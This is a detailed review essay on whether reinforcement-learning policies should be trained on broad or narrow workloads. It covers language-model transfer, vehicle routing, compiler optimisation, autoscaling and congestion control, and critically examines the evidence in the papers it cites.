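If reinforcement learning improves performance only on tasks close to those used in training, an operator has little choice but to train on the target workload. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested this for language models in two ways. They first compared 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning with the same models before that training, using 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and knowledge-based questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

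Individual models varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training domain, and six improved outside it. One programming model gained 30 points in its training domain and lost 23 outside it, but its starting model had solved only 0.5% of an easy set of programming problems, so training may largely have taught it to give answers in the expected form. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since 13 of the 18 models changed more favourably in their training domain than outside it. The published models also differ in training method and data.

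Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain. The mathematics specialist gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 points on the other two domains combined. None of the three improved significantly overall outside its own domain.

Within that total, mathematics training raised scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 65.2% to 68.9%. It brought no overall gain on knowledge-based questions. Scores rose by one to two points on a medical research benchmark and a fact-checking one, stayed level on law, and fell by 2.8 points on medical exam questions and 7.3 points on finance. Programming training was less useful for mathematics, and lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 74.7% to 70.0%.

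Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared ways of reasoning. They had one language model solve sample tasks and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning or checking. Mathematics and programming had the most similar mix of steps. This similarity could plausibly explain the transfer from mathematics to programming, but because the measure is symmetric, it doesn't explain why transfer in the opposite direction is weaker.

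These experiments show that narrow training transfers poorly, but that alone doesn't show that broad training does worse on the target. In a further run relevant to this question, the researchers trained a generalist on 13,333 problems from each domain, keeping the total roughly the same. Its mathematics accuracy fell by 3.62 points, whereas the specialist's had risen by 3.13.

A single benchmark, MATH-500, accounts for about 3.1 points of this apparently large loss from breadth. The generalist scored 66% on it, against 84% for the starting model. Five other results from runs that used only mathematics were also below the starting model, at 72–73%, although the main mathematics specialist scored 87%. Something other than mixing may therefore have lowered these scores. The generalist also trained on only a third as many mathematics problems as the specialist, so the comparison is relevant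 to someone who can do only one short run.

### Too little variety in the target's own data

The main argument against specialists is that a policy trained only on the target workload can still perform worse on it than other policies. This happened to the pumped-storage dispatch policy when it trained only on its planner's schedules. The compiler agent trained on GitHub programs also did worse on those programs than both agents trained on other workloads.

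The knowledge specialist of Hu and colleagues is a starker example. Its average training reward rose by 71%, yet it scored significantly worse than its starting model on the knowledge benchmarks, including a 10.6-point drop on finance. Its training questions came from a general collection covering many subjects, while the benchmarks tested particular fields, so the two were probably different workloads despite sharing the label "knowledge". A closer match in subject did not always help. Two of the 18 published models had trained specifically on finance, and both lost almost 4 points on the finance benchmark.

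An advocate of specialists can answer that these policies needed better data from the target, not data from elsewhere. The CoinRun results support this, since more levels from the same generator were enough to close the gap. But an operator may have only a few weeks of traffic records or a few thousand schedules. Other families can then supply variety that the target data lack, and that variety may help more than any conflict hurts. Which effect is larger depends on how much target data there is and how closely the other families resemble the target.

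### Generalist-specialist learning

Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, try to combine the benefits of generalist and specialist training. They started by comparing the two on two Procgen games, training either one generalist on 256 levels or a group of specialists on 4, 16 or 64 levels each, with the same total amount of experience. The generalist learned faster early on, but the specialists ended with higher scores. These were scores on the training levels, so memorisation may explain part of the specialists' lead.

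A small maze shows why a generalist can stop improving. The agent moves along a corridor that splits into five branches, and a number indicates which branch holds the goal. Early in training the number is irrelevant, because moving right is always correct. The agent learns to ignore it and then keeps heading for the middle branch, whatever the number is. A specialist with a single goal doesn't need the number, so it quickly learns its route.

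The method of Jia and colleagues uses such specialists to get the generalist moving again:

1. Train a generalist on all the levels until its average return stops improving.
2. Find the levels where it does worst and divide them into small groups. In most of the Procgen games, this meant 300 of 1,024 levels, in 75 groups of four.
3. Make a copy of the generalist for each group and train each copy on its own group only.
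4. Record successful episodes from these specialists, and from the generalist on the remaining levels.
5. Resume training the generalist on all the levels, now rewarding it both for its return and for acting as in the recordings.

In the maze, the recordings already show the routes, so the generalist only has to learn which number goes with which route. The method beat ordinary PPO on unseen levels in all seven Procgen games that the researchers considered hardest. In BigFish, for example, the score rose from 24.3 to 30.0. On a set of ten robot-arm tasks, success rose from 58% to 78%, though this test used the training tasks. The researchers counted the specialists' experience in the total, so the gains did not come from extra interaction with the games.

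Both stages of training matter. Specialists trained from scratch learned less efficiently than copies of a stalled generalist. When the generalist only imitated the recordings in the last step, without further trial and error, it scored 22.1 on new BigFish levels, below plain PPO. This is probably because specialists act differently in similar situations, which makes their recordings hard to imitate all at once.

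### Genet's training curriculum

Genet, the system that Xia and colleagues developed, keeps one policy throughout and changes how often it trains on each kind of network. It concentrates on conditions where the policy trails a hand-written rule, since the rule's score proves that a better result is possible there. For a network configuration p, such as a range of speeds and delays, the gap is

Gap(p) = R(rule, p) − R(policy, p).

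Training starts on the full range of configurations. In each round, the policy trains for ten iterations on the current mixture, and then a search procedure tries 15 configurations, estimating the gap for each from ten simulated networks. The configuration with the largest gap then receives 30% of the training, and the previous mixture keeps the other 70%. The search starts afresh each round because the policy's weak points change as it learns.

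Xia and colleagues considered training a policy on the networks where it falls furthest below the best possible score. This can fail because some networks are so erratic that no realistic policy can come close to that score. In one video-streaming example, the policy was further from the best possible score on one set of network recordings than on another. Training on the first set barely helped there and made the policy worse on the second, while training on the second set improved performance on both.

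Genet improved performance over ordinary training on the same wide range by 8–25% in video streaming, 14–24% in congestion control and 15% in load balancing. These figures are mainly for new networks from the trained range, though the paper also reports gains on unfamiliar ones. The results suggest that some of the apparent performance loss from training on a wide range comes from spreading training evenly over cases from which the policy learns little.

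After nine rounds of the curriculum, the original broad mixture's share of the training should be 0.7⁹, or about 4%, although Xia and colleagues put it at about 10%. They found little sign that the policy forgot earlier conditions, and reserving a minimum share for the original mixture made the results worse.

Genet depends on a reasonable baseline rule. Cubic, a standard congestion-control rule, performs badly when a network loses packets at random, so a policy seldom does worse than Cubic there. Genet would therefore give those networks little training time, even if the policy could still improve a lot on them. The operator also has to set the limits of the training range. A policy trained on links of up to 100 megabits a second gets no training at 1 gigabit, however well the curriculum distributes training within the range.

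## The case that model and environment design matter more than coverage

The arguments for generalists and for specialists are both about which workloads to train on. Some researchers think this choice matters less than the design of the model and the training environment.

When several policies would score equally well in training, the choice of network helps determine which of them training produces. In delivery routing, for example, rotating a map also rotates the best route, but a network that takes raw coordinates has to learn this from examples. A network built to ignore orientation would do exactly as well on a rotated map as on the original, without training on rotated maps. Adding rotated maps to the training data can only approximate this, and it uses training time.

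The training environment matters for a similar reason. A policy can rely less on memorised shortcuts in a task that requires long plans and careful reading than in a simple one.

Nobody can list every workload a policy will run on, so any training mixture leaves some out. A better model or environment design might help even on those. If so, training on one well-chosen family of workloads may be enough.

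### MixRoute's normalization layer

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this case for vehicle routing in *MixRoute*. They study the travelling salesman problem, a version with limited vehicle capacity in which each customer has a demand (the amount to be delivered), and a third version that also gives each customer a time window. The policy's reward is the negative of the total distance.

The researchers started from POMO, the routing network that Xiao and colleagues also used, and changed only its normalization layers. They trained it only on maps with 100 addresses placed uniformly at random in a square, for 6,500 rounds of 10,000 maps.

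POMO represents each stop with 128 numbers, called features. A normalization layer shifts and rescales these features to a standard average and spread, which makes training more stable. The common designs differ in what they average over:

- Instance normalization, POMO's original design, averages each feature over all the stops on one map.
- Layer normalization averages over the features of one stop.
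- Batch normalization averages each feature over all the stops in a batch of maps.

Instance normalization gives every map the same average for each feature, which removes some information about the map as a whole. The lost information may include whether demands are generally large or small.

MixRoute's layer combines all three designs:

1. It computes the three normalized versions of each stop's features.
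2. A small network called a gate takes the stop's own features and the map's average features, and produces three weights that add up to 1.
3. The layer uses these weights to combine the three versions into one, x̃.
4. It blends x̃ with the original features x, so that the output is (1 − α)x + αx̃. Training sets the value of α, which lies between 0 and 1.

### The 179 shifted tests

The benchmark has 54 patterns of address locations, including rings, stripes, clusters and grids, and applies them to all three problems. It adds five demand patterns and five vehicle capacities to the second problem, and seven time-window patterns to the third. The total is 179 test settings but only 71 different shifts, because each address pattern is used in all three problems.

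The demand tests vary the shape of the distribution separately from its scale. In training, each demand is a whole number from 1 to 9, vehicles carry 50 units, and the network receives each demand divided by the capacity. The five demand patterns keep demands between 1 and 9 and change only how often each value occurs. One pattern, for example, has no demands of 4, 5 or 6. The five capacity settings keep the training demands but set the capacity between 20 and 250, so the average input ranges from 0.25 to 0.02.

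The separation isn't perfect, because two of the demand patterns also change the average demand, from 5 to about 3.7 or 6.3, and changing the capacity also changes what a good plan looks like. 100 customers need about 25 routes at a capacity of 20 but only two or three at 250. Still, POMO's average gap to the reference solver was much larger on the capacity settings (8.34%) than on the demand patterns (1.49%).

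### MixRoute against models with broader training

The table compares MixRoute with other neural models by their average percentage gap to LKH3, a strong conventional solver. The overall averages include ordinary uniform maps.

| Model | Training | Travelling salesman, overall | Limited capacity, overall | Limited capacity, clustered maps | Limited capacity, changed capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
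| MixRoute | Uniform maps | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| POMO | Uniform maps | 1.70 | 2.83 | 3.25 | 8.34 |
| AMDKD-POMO | Several address patterns | 1.05 | 1.41 | 2.37 | 5.53 |
| LEHD-VCT+MEM | Varied capacities | – | 2.02 | 3.11 | 1.68 |

MixRoute had the lowest overall average on all three problems, although it trained on a single kind of map. It also reduced POMO's gap from 11.80% to 7.94% on CVRPLIB, a collection of realistic instances with up to 1,000 stops.

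About half of MixRoute's average lead over POMO comes from two of the 64 settings, where POMO failed badly. Both settings had limited capacity. POMO's gap was 43% when the addresses lay on a thin ring and 51% when they lay on two narrow, unequally filled lines, while MixRoute's gaps were −3% and 2%. (A negative gap means that the policy beat the solver.)

Broader training did better where it had covered the change being tested. The model trained on varied capacities had half of MixRoute's gap on changed capacities, and at a capacity of 250 its gap was 0.82%, compared with 8.75% for MixRoute. On clustered maps in the travelling salesman problem, AMDKD-POMO had a gap of 1.12%, compared with 2.12% for MixRoute. MixRoute also did worse than plain POMO when the width of the time windows changed, with a gap of 12.55% compared with 7.73%.

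### Released checkpoints and retrained models

Yi and colleagues ran the competing neural models from checkpoints that their developers had released. This avoids the risk of training a competitor badly, but it means the models differ in much more than coverage. AMDKD-POMO, for example, learned from specialist teachers, and its developers chose its training length for their own purposes. The fact that it lost to MixRoute is therefore weak evidence about how useful its broader training was.

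A more informative comparison retrains POMO, changing only the normalization layers. The average gaps on the limited-capacity problem, excluding the ordinary uniform maps, were as follows.

| Normalization | Average gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Instance (original POMO) | 3.17 |
| Layer | 1.76 |
| None | 1.41 |
| Batch | 1.06 |
| Mixed (MixRoute) | 0.88 |

The original POMO's figures match those of the released checkpoint exactly, so its training may have differed from that of the other models. But poor training probably doesn't explain its failures, because its gap on uniform maps was −0.93%, close to MixRoute's −1.03%.

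POMO with batch normalization, trained only on uniform maps, beat AMDKD-POMO, whose average on the same tests is about 1.6%. This is strong evidence that network design matters.

The evidence for mixing is weaker. Switching to batch normalization produces 92% of the gain that Yi and colleagues attribute to mixing, and removing normalization produces 77%. They trained MixRoute four times and published six groups of tests for all four runs. On the ring-shaped maps and the demand patterns, the single batch-normalization run beat three of the four MixRoute runs.

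### Four environments for language-model agents

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a paper from Meta, examines how the choice of training environment affects transfer. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. Besides WebShop and AlfWorld, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

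The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers first had it imitate expert demonstrations, along with some of its own attempts at AlfWorld and WebShop. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning in a single environment, with three seeds.

They measured two properties of each environment. State information richness is the average number of characters in the text that describes the current state. Planning complexity is the average number of steps in an attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. The table gives both measures and the percentage success rates in the other environments.

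| Trained on | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | AlfWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| AlfWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Agents trained on SciWorld did best in other environments, followed by those trained on Sokoban, WebShop and AlfWorld. The researchers conclude that environments with a lot of information and long plans preserve general ability best, and that realism matters less. Their main example is performance on SciWorld, where the agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, scored 13.0 and the agent trained on AlfWorld's realistic household chores scored 10.0.

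"Preserve" fits because all 12 transfer scores are below the starting policy's. Sokoban training lowered the SciWorld score less than AlfWorld training did and slightly more than WebShop training did.

Even the Sokoban agent's advantage over the AlfWorld agent may come from having learned less in training. At 150 steps, AlfWorld training had raised the model's score on the training environment by 60.6 points, and Sokoban training by only 35.7. After 300 steps of Sokoban training, the gain on Sokoban rose to 68.4 points and the SciWorld score fell to 9.7, just below the AlfWorld agent's. The Sokoban agent still led on WebShop, 36.9 to 30.5.

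Four environments are too few to establish which properties matter. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so an unrelated measure would have a one in 24 chance of matching the transfer ranking perfectly. Neither measure matches it perfectly, and the researchers chose both after seeing the results. The planning measure is also hard to separate from difficulty. Because failures count as 50 steps, it ranks the environments in exactly the reverse order of the starting policy's success rates. The researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

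### Irrelevant text and step-by-step reasoning

Changing an environment gives better evidence than comparing different environments. In one experiment, half of the training episodes included irrelevant text in the agent's observations, such as a description of a monitor showing a random shopping page in a household scene. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

They tested this with three training environments and two starting policies, one of which had skipped the imitation stage. Of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, 11 rose, three fell and one did not change. WebShop training, for example, had cut the AlfWorld score from 21.9 to 17.0, but with the added text it raised it to 25.8. The combined score in unfamiliar environments rose by 6% to 33%, calculated from the published success rates. (The researchers report gains of up to 42.5%, but their figures for the policy that skipped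 imitation don't match those rates.)

This is evidence that a small change to one environment can improve transfer. It doesn't clearly favour design over coverage, though, because random text also makes the training observations more varied. Adding the same irrelevant passage every time would help separate the two explanations. If the amount of text is what matters, a fixed passage should work about as well as a changing one.

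Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect in some cases. After training on AlfWorld, an agent that reasoned in writing before each action scored 30.5 on WebShop, while one trained and tested without it scored 1.0. Their gains on AlfWorld itself were much closer, at 60.6 and 51.3 points. The comparison lacks a score for the starting policy without reasoning, so some of the WebShop difference may have existed before training.

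The study also contains evidence that coverage matters. After training on Sokoban, the policy that skipped imitation lost 56% of its WebShop score, while the policy that had practised WebShop during the imitation stage lost 11%. The imitation stage did not include Sokoban, and training on WebShop lowered the Sokoban score by 36% for the policy with imitation but raised it by 2% for the policy without imitation.

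### The Indoor-Training Effect

The best training environment for a workload may even be simpler than the workload itself. In *Look Around!*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variations in all. In the noisy variations, they drew new random noise before every game and added it to the probabilities that govern what happens after each action, so a PacMan ghost might suddenly jump across the grid.

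They then compared two agents on the noisy game, one trained on it and the other trained on the ordinary game. In several variations, the agent trained on the ordinary game scored higher. They named this the Indoor-Training Effect, after a tennis player who learns faster indoors, away from the wind. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reports the same effect without artificial noise. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

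The effect is statistically reliable in those variations (p < 0.001), but each result averages 500 agents, enough to detect even a small difference. The researchers show its size only in learning curves and give no average across games. Most agents used simple algorithms that store a separate value for each action in each state. A check on PacMan with DQN, which uses a neural network, gave similar results.

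To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues calculated the share of state-action combinations that only one agent in each pair had tried. When that share was small, the agent trained in the ordinary game tended to do at least as well as the other, perhaps because the rules are easier to learn without noise. When it was large, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares the second case to a player who practises only forehands indoors and then needs a backhand.

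The correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward was modest, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. These correlations should be negative under the stated definitions, so the researchers presumably subtracted the rewards in the opposite order.

No policy can beat the best one for its own workload, so the agents trained on noisy games must have learned less than they could have. They trained for only 1,000 games, with a fixed learning rate that keeps their estimates shifting in response to random events. More games and a shrinking learning rate might remove the effect. But when training is limited, the less noisy environment would still be the better choice.

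Adding irrelevant text helped the language-model agents, while removing random jumps helped the game-playing ones. These results are compatible because an agent can learn to ignore irrelevant text, but random jumps change the outcome of its actions and make good moves harder to recognise.

### CompilerDream

*CompilerDream* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed both the model and the training data for the compiler problem that Cummins and colleagues studied, choosing passes to make programs smaller. Its agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how each pass will change a program, and then practises on predicted sequences instead of running the compiler every time.

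The policy was trained on 110,240 solutions to programming-contest problems and tested on eight other collections of programs. It matched or beat versions trained on the same kind of program as the test collection. The clearest win was on NPB, a set of NASA benchmarks, where it reduced code size by a further 3%. This is unsurprising, since the specialist had only 22 NPB programs to train on.

Two further comparisons separate the model's effect from that of the data. Trained on the same contest programs, the world-model agent beat PPO on seven of the eight collections. On cBench, a standard compiler benchmark, it scored 1.036 against PPO's 1.010, where 1 equals the result of the compiler's own size-reduction setting. Part of this advantage came from redesigning the reward. Most passes don't shrink the program themselves but prepare it for later ones, so the researchers spread each reward over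 several steps. Without this change, the agent fell behind PPO on four collections.

The same model did better on all five collections tested when it was trained on contest programs than when it was trained on programs randomly generated by Csmith. Csmith can produce unlimited programs, so quantity alone wasn't enough. The result can be read as support for design, because contest programs are a single well-chosen family, or for breadth, because that family contains solutions to thousands of different problems.

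### Crossing model design with training coverage

Testing whether design can replace coverage requires varying both in the same experiment. *MixRoute* and *CompilerDream* each report three of the four combinations needed. *CompilerDream* does not report results for PPO trained on Csmith programs. *MixRoute* reports average gaps on the limited-capacity problem, but not for a model with both mixed normalization and broad training.

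| | Uniform maps only | Several address patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalization | 2.83% (POMO) | 1.41% (AMDKD-POMO) |
| Mixed normalization | 0.72% (MixRoute) | Not tested |

If broad training adds nothing once the network is well designed, the missing model should also have a gap of about 0.72%. If the two improvements add up, broad training should lower the gap by another 1.42 points, to about −0.70%. A result in between would mean that the benefits of design and coverage partly overlap, and a gap above 0.72% would mean that broad training hurts a well-designed network.

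These predictions are rough because AMDKD-POMO uses a different training method, so the experimenter should retrain all four models on the same number of maps and test them on patterns that none of them trained on. One MixRoute run on this problem took 91 hours on a single graphics card, so ten runs of each of the four models would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly eight days on 20 cards. The experimenter should also report results for each kind of shift as well as on average, because a better network may handle new address patterns and still need training on varied capacities.

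The CoinRun experiment of Cobbe and colleagues trained a three-layer network and a deeper one on different numbers of levels. After training on 100 levels, the deeper network did no better than the other on new levels, but after 4,000 it beat even the three-layer network trained on an unlimited supply. In that game, a better network reduced the variety needed in training but couldn't make up for having very little. The experiment tested only one workload family, so the result may not hold for a different one.

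## The case for judging learned policies against a tuned fixed rule

An operator considering a learned policy usually already has a controller, often a few lines of code with one or two thresholds. The operator needs to know whether the policy will still beat that controller when the workload changes, and comparing learned policies with one another doesn't show this. A policy trained on a different workload may recover 95% of a specialist's gain while both do worse than the existing controller.

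Something like this happened in the compiler experiment of Cummins and colleagues. On GitHub programs, the agent trained on TensorFlow code did better than the other two, but all three did slightly worse than the compiler's own size-reduction setting, so an operator would do better to use that setting.

The useful quantity is the policy's margin over the rule on each test family:

margin(i,j) = R(i,j) − R(rule,j).

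The rule's score also helps show whether a new workload is simply harder, as it does with a second simulator. Supporters of this view put the burden of proof on the learned policy because a simple rule takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect.

### The server-scaling benchmark in full

Zhang and colleagues trained six algorithms (PPO, A2C, DQN, SAC, TD3 and DDPG) on random-walk traffic for 50,000 steps, five times each, and tested the resulting policies on all six traffic patterns. TD3 and DDPG mostly failed.

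The fixed rule aims to keep processor load at 70%. At each step it sets

replicas = ⌈current replicas × load / 70⌉,

rounding up and staying between 1 and 10. Two replicas at 90% load therefore become three. The table gives the average number of violations (steps with slow or failed responses), with each policy's extra resource cost relative to the rule in brackets.

| Policy | Steady | Cyclical | Random walk (training) | Bursty | Rising | Spike |
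|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 0 (+41%) | 0 (+36%) | 12.6 (+13%) | 13.7 (+24%) | 0 (+18%) | 19.1 (+43%) |
| A2C | 0 (+45%) | 0.1 (+44%) | 12.9 (+31%) | 12.4 (+52%) | 0.2 (+12%) | 23.3 (+71%) |
| DQN | 0.1 (+41%) | 5.3 (+36%) | 31.2 (+13%) | 17.4 (+16%) | 6.1 (+18%) | 32.5 (+48%) |
| SAC | 0 (+64%) | 0 (+60%) | 1.9 (+28%) | 8.1 (+48%) | 0 (+30%) | 18.9 (+86%) |

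The rule costs less than all four learned policies on every traffic pattern. On steady, cyclical and rising traffic it also has no violations, so the learned policies' extra cost brings no benefit. On the spike it has fewer violations than any of them, but the learned policies vary so much between training runs that the difference may be chance. On bursty traffic, however, all four have fewer violations than the rule.

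The unit of the violation counts is unclear. DDPG averages 989 violations on rising traffic, which is impossible if an episode has 240 steps and each counts at most once. It is therefore safer to use the counts to compare policies than to read them as shares of an hour. The rule also scored exactly the same in all five of its runs, which suggests that each pattern was a single stretch of traffic, replayed each time. The rule might have scored better or worse on a different hour of bursts.

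Whether the rule is better overall depends on how heavily violations are weighted against replica use. On bursty traffic, PPO runs about half a replica more than the rule on average, or roughly eight extra replica-steps for each violation it avoids. The training reward weights one violation the same as 100 replica-steps, so by that standard PPO is clearly the better choice on bursty traffic.

Zhang and colleagues say that policies which generalize well use extra resources, which they call a "transfer tax". Their main example is SAC, which has fewer violations than PPO on bursty traffic but costs 19% more. On the training workload, SAC also has fewer violations than PPO and costs 14% more. It seems to be more cautious on every workload, and the cost of that caution isn't a transfer tax. Measuring such a tax would require specialists trained on the other workload patterns, and the benchmark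 has none.

### Calibration is also fitting

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule "simply does not overfit" because it does not train on any workload. This is plausible in one sense. The rule has one main parameter, while each policy network has about 69,000, so the rule has far less capacity to fit the quirks of a particular hour of traffic.

A rule can still suit one family better than another, though. Someone who calibrates its parameters θ on family i chooses

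θ_i = the θ that maximizes R(θ, i),

and the score on another family, R(θ_i, j), can fall short of R(θ_j, j) just as a specialist's can. Rules therefore need a train-by-test table of their own.

The benchmark doesn't include a tuned fixed rule, because its researchers did not calibrate the rule on any of the six patterns. They took the 70% target from what they describe as the default production setting. They also set the simulator's processor response so that the rule would add replicas at about 100 requests a minute per replica, which may favour the rule.

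The failed DDPG policy supplies part of the missing test because it always ran a single replica, which is the simplest fixed rule. On steady traffic, this rule cost half as much as the 70% rule and averaged only 0.9 violations, so an operator who calibrated on steady traffic using the benchmark's own reward would have preferred it. On rising traffic, it produced the 989 violations, more than four times as many as random actions. Calibrating the load target instead would do less damage, since even a rule with a high target eventually adds replicas. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that fixed rules transfer simply because nobody trained them.

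The best setting can also differ widely between workloads in other systems. Kanellis, Yadalam and colleagues (2025), in *From Good to Great*, studied HeMem, a program that moves frequently used data into a computer's fastest memory. By default, HeMem counts a block of data as frequently used after eight sampled reads. The best threshold was 12 to 20 reads for one workload and 1 or 2 for another, so a rule calibrated on either workload would have had the wrong threshold for the other. Adjusting this threshold and one other setting improved performance by up to 29% on the first workload and 36% on the second.

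Autoscaling rules are also sensitive to their settings. In *ScaleBench*, Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026) ran the standard Kubernetes rule on a simulated online shop and found that 1.00% of requests were too slow with a 50% load target and 4.71% with an 80% target. They used one application and one traffic recording, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other applications or traffic.

The result of the comparison can depend on how much the rule is tuned. *Autothrottle* (2022), which presents a resource manager for cloud services, tested nine load thresholds for its baseline rule and kept the best one for each application and each traffic recording. This makes the baseline hard to beat, but an operator couldn't choose a threshold this way for traffic that hasn't arrived yet.

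*ARGOS* makes a cleaner comparison. Its policies control a service that maps movement around a city, adjusting how much area each map covers, how much data it samples and how often it refreshes. For each of five workload profiles, the researchers tried nine constant settings, picked the best using one set of random seeds and tested it on another. DQN and PPO policies trained separately for each profile earned 67–72% of the constant setting's reward. They could have learned to move to that setting and stay there, so their training left a lot of room for improvement.

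An untuned threshold rule in the same study also beat DQN and PPO on average. But under sustained heavy load, its reward fell almost to zero (0.006 and 0.035 in two versions of the system), while the rewards for DQN and PPO stayed between 0.255 and 0.330. A study that compared the learned policies only with this rule could have found them better or worse than a fixed rule, depending on the load profile.

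### Aurora outside its training range

Congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared network, has the longest record of such comparisons. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a controller called Aurora in a simple simulator with one sender and unchanging links, then tested it on emulated networks with conditions well outside the training ranges.

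| Property | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed (megabits a second) | 1.2–6 | 1–128 |
| Delay (milliseconds) | 50–500 | 1–512 |
| Queue (packets) | 2–2,981 | 1–10,000 |
| Random packet loss | 0–5% | 0–8% |

Aurora used nearly all of the available capacity at every link speed tested, up to more than 20 times the fastest in training. Its design probably helped, because its inputs are ratios and trends, such as current delay divided by the lowest delay so far, and it changes its sending rate by a percentage. Its inputs can therefore be similar on a link of 6 megabits per second and one of 100.

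The learned policy did badly at a delay of 1 millisecond. Jay and colleagues attribute this to the emulator's packet processing, which adds about a millisecond of noise that the training simulator lacked. So the failure had more to do with this missing noise than with the range of delays.

Jay and colleagues compared Aurora with several hand-designed controllers, including Cubic. Aurora performed better than Cubic under random packet loss, which Cubic treats as congestion. But the range tests used a single sender, and later work found that Aurora performed poorly when several senders competed. Jay and colleagues had warned that Aurora might treat other traffic unfairly. They suggested detecting when a network differs greatly from the training conditions and falling back on a conventional controller.

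### Learned controllers against Cubic and BBRv3

*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compared three newer learned controllers, Orca, Sage and Astraea, with two hand-designed ones, Cubic and Google's BBRv3, which estimates a link's capacity and delay. The learned controllers used the trained models that their developers had released.

In one test, a single sender ran for 300 seconds while the link speed and round-trip delay changed to new random values every ten seconds. Speeds ranged from 1 to 100 megabits a second and delays from 20 to 200 milliseconds. Over 50 repetitions, Cubic sent the most data and BBRv3 was close behind. Astraea achieved less than half the possible rate, and Sage did worst.

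Orca and Astraea treat the lowest delay measured so far as normal and any increase as congestion. Their training varied the link speed but not the underlying delay, which seems to be why they slowed down unnecessarily when a route became longer.

In another test, the delay stayed at 100 milliseconds while the link speed and the random loss rate both varied, the latter between 0 and 5%. The three learned controllers did slightly better than before, while Cubic and BBRv3 did very badly. Cubic slows down whenever packets go missing, and BBRv3 limits its sending once losses exceed 2%, which is below the average loss in this test. The home workload of both rules is, in effect, networks that lose few packets except through congestion. Running only one of the two tests would give the wrong idea of how learned and hand-designed controllers compare.

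The choice of score also matters. Astraea learned to share links fairly on networks with delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Beyond that range it still used the available capacity but divided it less evenly among senders. A test of total throughput would have missed the loss of fairness.

### Searching for bad conditions

The average score over a held-out family depends on how often each context occurs:

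average(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from the family.

The worst-case score depends only on which contexts the experimenter allows:

worst(π) = min R(π, c) over all allowed c.

Random testing is a poor way to estimate a policy's worst case. If a policy fails in one hour out of 1,000, a test of 200 random hours has only an 18% chance of including such an hour. Adversarial search instead looks for bad conditions by testing candidates and adjusting them to make the policy do worse.

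In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to set the link speed step by step while a controller ran. Without limits, the adversary alternated between 1 and 96 megabits a second, which would hurt any controller and so reveals little. They therefore capped the average change between steps at 48 megabits a second. They also penalised the adversary when queues were shorter than normal, because a controller can shorten queues just by sending less.

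They trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept each adversary's most damaging speed pattern, and ran all six controllers on all six patterns. For comparison, they also ran each controller on ten random patterns with the same limits and averaged its results. The table gives the percentage of link capacity used.

| Controller | Type | Random patterns | Worst pattern found | Drop |
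|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Fixed rule | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| Orca | Learned | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12.1 |
| Cubic | Fixed rule | 94.5 | 75.7 | 18.8 |
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| LP | Fixed rule | 85.6 | 56.0 | 29.6 |
| Vegas | Fixed rule | 65.2 | 48.4 | 16.7 |

The two learned controllers lost less than any of the fixed rules, evidence against the idea that simple rules are naturally more robust. Chen and colleagues found that Orca followed changes in speed more closely than Cubic did. However, Orca is only partly learned, because its network periodically adjusts an underlying conventional controller.

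These results are also consistent with Orca's poor showing in the 2025 comparison. The adversary changed only the link speed and kept the delay at 10 milliseconds, so it did not test the kind of change that had hurt Orca most.

A search finds a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one. The adversary trained against Cubic reduced Cubic's link use only to 86.8%, while the pattern designed for Vegas reduced it to 75.7%. Every controller's link use may be lower in its true worst case, and bad cases may have been harder to find for the learned controllers.

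Orca also improved after further training in which a fifth of the speed patterns were adversarial. Its score on the pattern designed against it rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, with little change on random patterns. A fairer test of robustness would be to train a new adversary against the retrained version.

Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, deal with impossible conditions in a different way. A link with no capacity defeats every controller, so they search for conditions where the target does badly and another controller does well. When higher scores are better, the search maximizes

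(reference score − target score) / max(reference score, target score).

The reference controller's result proves that a better score was achievable. Genet uses a similar gap to choose training conditions.

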